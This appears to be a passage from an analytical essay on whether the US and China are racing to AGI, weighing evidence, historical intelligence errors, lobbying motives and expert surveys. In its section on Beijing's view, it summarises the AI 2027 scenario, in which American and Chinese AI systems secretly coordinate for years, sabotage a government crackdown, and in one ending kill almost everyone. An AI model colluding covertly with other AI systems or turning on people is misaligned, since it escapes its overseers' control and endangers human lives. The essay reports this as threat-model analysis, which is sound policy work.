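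Other evidence suggests that the state sees these companies as strategic assets. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement that it would put 1 trillion yuan into AI, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The bank's money is for the whole industry, including its suppliers, and the travel advice would make sense for any company with valuable secrets. Still, both would seem unlikely if the government were as uninterested as Hsu reported.

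### The "most dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, made the fullest case against the claim that the US and China are racing for global dominance in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he argues that this story began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He writes that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

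Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that he finds no evidence that Chinese leaders think reaching AGI first would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't deny that China wants excellent AI or that its companies compete with American ones. His later article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that no race to AGI was under way, although some people seemed to believe one had started.

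Going by Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition of a race, China would look more like it was racing to build AGI if its leaders started describing AGI as decisive for national power, in speeches to officials as well as to foreigners. Another sign would be the government merging the leading laboratories, or taking chips from some companies to give one project enough for a huge training run. So far DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have continued to compete with each other for chips, staff and customers.

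Sudden secrecy would be another sign of a state programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Chinese companies still publish detailed papers and give away many of their models, although some no longer give away their best ones. That could be the start of such a programme, but a company that wants customers to pay for its best model would do the same.

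A secret programme could exist without any of these signs, but it would be harder to hide than a group of researchers because it would need a large number of advanced chips, which American officials and analysts try to track.

The strongest reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the Chinese state may not need to race to build AGI. Liang and Wu say they want to build it, and the party could take over whatever they built. The government could end up in control of AGI without having planned it, much as the US government could if an American company built it first. This is a good reason to watch Chinese companies as closely as Chinese policy. But making this argument means giving up the claim that Beijing is pursuing AGI to dominate other countries, and it leaves open what Beijing would do with AGI.

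The race claim could also become true because people believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the claim becomes widely accepted. Political scientists call this a security dilemma: one state's defensive steps look to another like preparation for attack, and the other responds in kind. Chinese officials can read the commission's recommendation and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. If China began a crash programme in response, it would look to Americans like proof that the commission had been right.

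### Putin's remark about ruling the world

The most quoted statement by an authoritarian leader about AI is Putin's remark that whoever leads in it will become "the ruler of the world". He was speaking to pupils in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, and schools across the country watched by video link. He also told them that AI was the future of all humankind, with colossal opportunities and threats that are hard to predict.

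Elon Musk responded within days that competition between countries for AI superiority would be the most likely cause of a third world war. Writers on the AI race have quoted the remark he was responding to ever since, often as evidence that authoritarian rulers hope to dominate the world with AI.

People who quote Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world usually leave out what he said next. He said that he would not want anyone to have such a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. In May 2019, he told a meeting about AI that anyone who secured a monopoly in it would rule the world. In 2023, he complained about the dominance of Western AI models and called such a foreign monopoly in Russia unacceptable and dangerous.

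Taken together, the three statements sound more like a weaker country's fear of someone else's monopoly than a plan for its own. In 2017 Russia was already far behind the United States and China in AI, and Putin must have known that it was unlikely to win. The promise to share is weak evidence of his intentions, since rulers make such promises easily and Russia had no lead to share.

The remark is better evidence that a powerful autocrat believes the second premise of government capture, that a large enough lead in AI brings power over other countries. Amodei and Aschenbrenner believe it too. A ruler who believes this and expects to lose the race has the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, whether or not he wants to rule the world himself. Putin described his plans for Ukraine at much greater length, and they never depended on AI.

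## Whether weak evidence is enough to act on

People who accept that the evidence for government capture is weak can still argue for acting on it. If an authoritarian state used AI to take control of other governments, the loss would be vast and perhaps permanent, because the state could use the same AI to put down every later revolt. Its rulers might be hiding their intentions, or might form new ones once they had the means. Proof might arrive only when the state was too far ahead to stop. Amodei argues in the same way against relying on nuclear deterrence.

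The point about proof is the most debatable. Signs such as a merger of China's leading laboratories could appear long before anyone moved against a foreign government, which would give other countries time to respond. But nobody knows whether such signs would come early enough. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (*AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026) asked American national security practitioners whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI-like systems, and 39 percent were confident they would while another 39 percent were sceptical.

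### Weighing one disaster against another

The precautionary argument relies on expected loss, the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1 percent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, so removing that chance is worth up to $10,000. By the same arithmetic, a tiny reduction in the chance of a permanent world dictatorship could be worth a great deal.

That calculation leaves out any harm the precaution itself might do. Suppose the precaution is for the United States to race to build superintelligence before China. Racing could lead to war if China attacked to stop it, or to AI that nobody could control if companies cut their safety testing to save time. With those dangers included:

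net benefit of racing = p·L − q·M

Here p is how much racing lowers the chance of capture, and L is the loss from capture. The other two letters stand for how much racing raises the chance of war or uncontrollable AI (q) and the loss from that (M). The formula ignores ordinary costs such as money. If both disasters would be equally bad, and each counts as a loss of 100, the net benefit could be any of these:

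| | Racing adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of war or uncontrollable AI | Racing adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Racing lowers the chance of capture by 2 points | +1.5 | −1 |
| Racing lowers the chance of capture by 0.1 points | −0.4 | −2.9 |

Racing has a net benefit in only one of the four cases, but that isn't evidence against it, since other numbers would give other results. The table does show that we can't decide whether to race just by stressing how terrible capture would be. If both disasters were ten times worse, every figure would be ten times larger and none would change sign. The sign depends on whether p is larger than q. If human extinction is twice as bad as capture, racing has to remove two points of capture risk for every point of extinction risk it adds.

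Nobody knows p, which depends on all five premises of government capture and on how much racing would change them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) writes that researchers have given relatively little rigorous attention to how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. Its own report on the subject relies on what it calls "informed speculation".

Nobody knows q either, and people who study unsafe AI disagree widely about it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would fall. The article describes his fear as being about AI itself, not China, and calls his view an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

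Better evidence about q may exist, but outsiders can't see it. In November 2026 METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that AI development at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic kept the most important data out of the published version, saying competitors could use it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI, and the practitioners disagreed. About a third said less than 1 percent, 12 percent said 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

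The answer also depends on the precaution. Helping small water companies secure their computers would make Volt Typhoon's work harder and would hardly raise the chance of war or of unsafe AI. Because q is close to zero, a small p is enough to justify it. Chip controls are harder to judge because they could give American companies a longer lead, and therefore more time for safety work, but might also make Beijing more willing to take risks. A race to superintelligence probably has the largest q of the three, so it needs the strongest evidence.

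In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to precaution in general. When every option carries serious risks, a rule against taking serious risks forbids them all, including doing nothing.

### Past mistakes in both directions

Critics of the precautionary argument point out that governments have often exaggerated foreign threats. In late 1957 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet launch sites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had more.

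In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, made the precautionary argument about Iraq. She said there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Saddam Hussein could get a nuclear weapon, but that the United States didn't want the "smoking gun" to be a mushroom cloud. The next month, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, which began a war that killed more than 100,000 civilians, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

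The agencies had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier, when they and the international nuclear inspectors missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors learned after the war that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium on a large scale, at sites the United States hadn't known to bomb. A presidential commission later concluded that embarrassment over this failure had made analysts more inclined to assume the worst in 2002.

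The Soviet Union hid an even larger programme. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make them. Western governments suspected this but learned its scale only after one of the programme's senior scientists defected in 1989. A Chinese promise never to seek hegemony could be just as false, and foreign intelligence agencies could miss the evidence.

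These cases can't show whether exaggeration is more common than complacency, because people remember the most spectacular errors of both kinds. They are better evidence on whether proof would come too late. Good photographs disproved the missile gap within a year of Kennedy's election. In early 2003, United Nations inspectors were already in Iraq, had found no banned stockpiles and were asking for more time. In both cases, getting better information was possible and far less risky than acting on the fear.

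Information about AI may be harder to get than information about missiles. Analysts can count missile launchers in satellite photographs, and governments can try to count chips, but photographs can't show how good a model is or what a ruler intends to do with it.

### Who gains from the claim

Some critics think the belief that China is a threat comes largely from people who profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to ask for contracts, public money and lighter regulation.

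Technology companies and investors have publicly cited competition with China when arguing against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm warned that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

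In the most damaging example, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

Transformer has more trouble showing that companies' lobbying caused American policy. It lists officials' former jobs, political donations and shared funders, and says that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking. Those links make some influence likely, but officials who already feared China might have chosen like-minded advisers. Transformer also traces the American fear of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan, and accepts that some people who talk about the race sincerely believe in it.

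The article discloses most of its connections to the people and organisations it discusses. Its main source is a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, so the article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race is largely a fiction. Transformer's biggest funder has close links with Anthropic and has also paid for work at RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that the article says promoted the race claim. Transformer does criticise other organisations that its funder supports, which counts in its favour.

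Someone's motive for making a claim should affect how far people trust their word, but it can't show that the claim is false. Altman's 2017 statement rested on his word alone, so his need for money was a good reason to doubt it. The American report on Volt Typhoon, by contrast, describes what the hackers did in enough detail for other security experts to assess. Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which Transformer says now manages over $1.5 billion, gives him a reason to keep predicting an AI race, but he may have started the fund because he already expected one.

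Opponents of chip controls have interests too. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls the controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stricter controls. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Anthropic and Nvidia draw opposite conclusions from the same contest with China, and each favours the policy that suits its business.

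### How fear can start a race

Even a sincere and careful government could make the threat worse by preparing for it, because an American race to AGI might persuade Beijing to start racing too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma like this is more severe when attackers have an advantage over defenders, so each side fears being too late, and when neither side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones.

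AI seems to meet the second condition, since the same data centre can be used to run hospital software, look for flaws in a rival's power grid or train the next model. It is less clear whether AI meets the first. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, about hacking. Over half expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, but 81 percent also expected it to improve every defensive capability listed. If people believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, attackers will appear to have the advantage even if that belief is wrong.

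The missile gap had this kind of effect. Kennedy went ahead with a large missile programme even after the gap turned out to be imaginary, and by 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind. Most historians think this imbalance was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet Union built so many long-range missiles that by about 1970 it had more land-based ones than the United States. It might have built many of them anyway, but American fear of a Soviet lead gave it another reason.

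A little direct evidence suggests that the same thing is happening with AI. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is only one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way for American policy to weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who don't want a race.

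Jervis also described the opposite mistake of encouraging an aggressive rival by backing down, as Britain and France did when they let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Because the security dilemma arises when an arms buildup frightens a nervous rival, it is a good argument against racing only if China mainly wants to be safe. China's record suggests that safety is largely its aim in relations with distant countries, but much less so with Taiwan.

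### The view from Beijing

In Panickssery's "protection from conquest" threat model, China's government is the one at risk of being overthrown. He calls wanting to overthrow it a "bellicose" position, though one that somebody could hold. The possibility gives the Chinese government a reason to fear an American lead even if it doesn't want to conquer anyone.

Panickssery gives *AI 2027* as one example of this threat model. It is a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by a team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The United States and China race towards superintelligence, and the story then splits into two endings. Panickssery writes that the "race" ending is based on the assumption that a lead in AI will make Americans want to overthrow the Chinese government.

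The overthrow comes in the other ending, "slowdown", in which the United States pauses to make its AI safer, keeps its lead and signs a treaty with China. Around 2030, protests for democracy spread across China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its crackdown. A bloodless coup follows, aided by drones, and then free elections are held. American and Chinese AI systems had been planning this together for years. In the "race" ending, the Chinese government survives until the AI systems of both countries turn on humanity and kill almost everyone.

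Panickssery is therefore right that the scenario includes regime change in China, but wrong about which ending it happens in. The Communist Party falls in the ending that goes well for most of humanity, after America has been cautious and China has signed a treaty. This is more worrying for a Chinese reader than Panickssery's version, because a Chinese planner could conclude that neither American restraint nor a treaty would protect the party, and that the party shouldn't trust AI systems it can't fully inspect.

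The planner should also remember that *AI 2027* is a forecast by private researchers and that its endings aren't American policy. But Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the planner another reason for concern. It proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and then share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Transformer describes this as telling authoritarian states to become liberal democracies or face a stronger army. Amodei's wording is softer, since the coalition's worst adversaries would only have to give up competing with democracies, but that might not reassure Beijing.

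The United States has also tried to undermine other governments, including China's. In the 1950s the CIA trained Tibetan rebels and sent agents into China to stir up resistance to the new communist government. The United States has since removed leaders in several other countries, most recently in Venezuela. But it has never invaded China, despite being much stronger for most of the time since 1949.

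Chinese leaders can therefore make the same precautionary argument as American hawks. Losing power would be permanent for them, American intentions could change at the next election, and proof of a threat might come too late. They also have better evidence about the United States than Americans have about China on the first and third premises of government capture, which are a large lead in AI and a willingness to overthrow foreign governments. If both governments act on the argument, both will race for the lead in AI, and the one that expects to lose will have a reason to sabotage the other.

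An early consequence could be that China abandons its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Panickssery notes that China is the only nuclear power to make this promise unconditionally, and that at face value it would apply even during an overwhelming conventional invasion. No one can be sure that China would keep the promise. But a government that expected drones or hacking to bring it down would have a strong reason to drop it, which would make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. The growth began before most governments took AGI seriously, so AI probably wasn't the original cause.

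### What experts say they fear

The best-known surveys of experts don't directly estimate the unknown probabilities, because they cover a different danger. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is part of a series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project, collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About 10 percent of the people it invited responded.

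According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, roughly 70 percent of the researchers thought that authoritarian regimes using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. About as many said the same about growing inequality and about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer than half thought a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved that much concern.

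The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, similarly found that more than half of researchers were seriously concerned about AI strengthening authoritarian control. Its wording, which Pillay (2024) quotes in *TIME*, was about rulers using AI to control "their population", so neither result shows that researchers fear AI being used to take control of foreign governments.

Large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which worried 77 percent of respondents in the latest survey, is closer to government capture because a foreign state could carry it out. But a political party, a company or the country's own government could also do so.

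For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They gave the centralisation of power more than a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports the chance as 18 percent by 2030, with catastrophe defined as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion. Power could centralise in an AI company or in the experts' own governments as easily as in the Chinese government. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, which suggests that their ranking of the risks is more reliable than their estimates.

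Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey is more relevant because it covered people whose work involves foreign threats. Of the 111 respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government. The sample came from professional contacts and included only people based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is safe, supported the survey. Nearly three-quarters of respondents placed misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three AI threats to American security. Just over half expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected AI to lower it.

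Those answers support the fear that AI could make a war more likely, which is a reason both for and against racing. None of the figures is an estimate of the chance that one state will use AI to take control of another's government. AI researchers would have no special knowledge of that chance, since it depends as much on armies, alliances and party politics as on AI.
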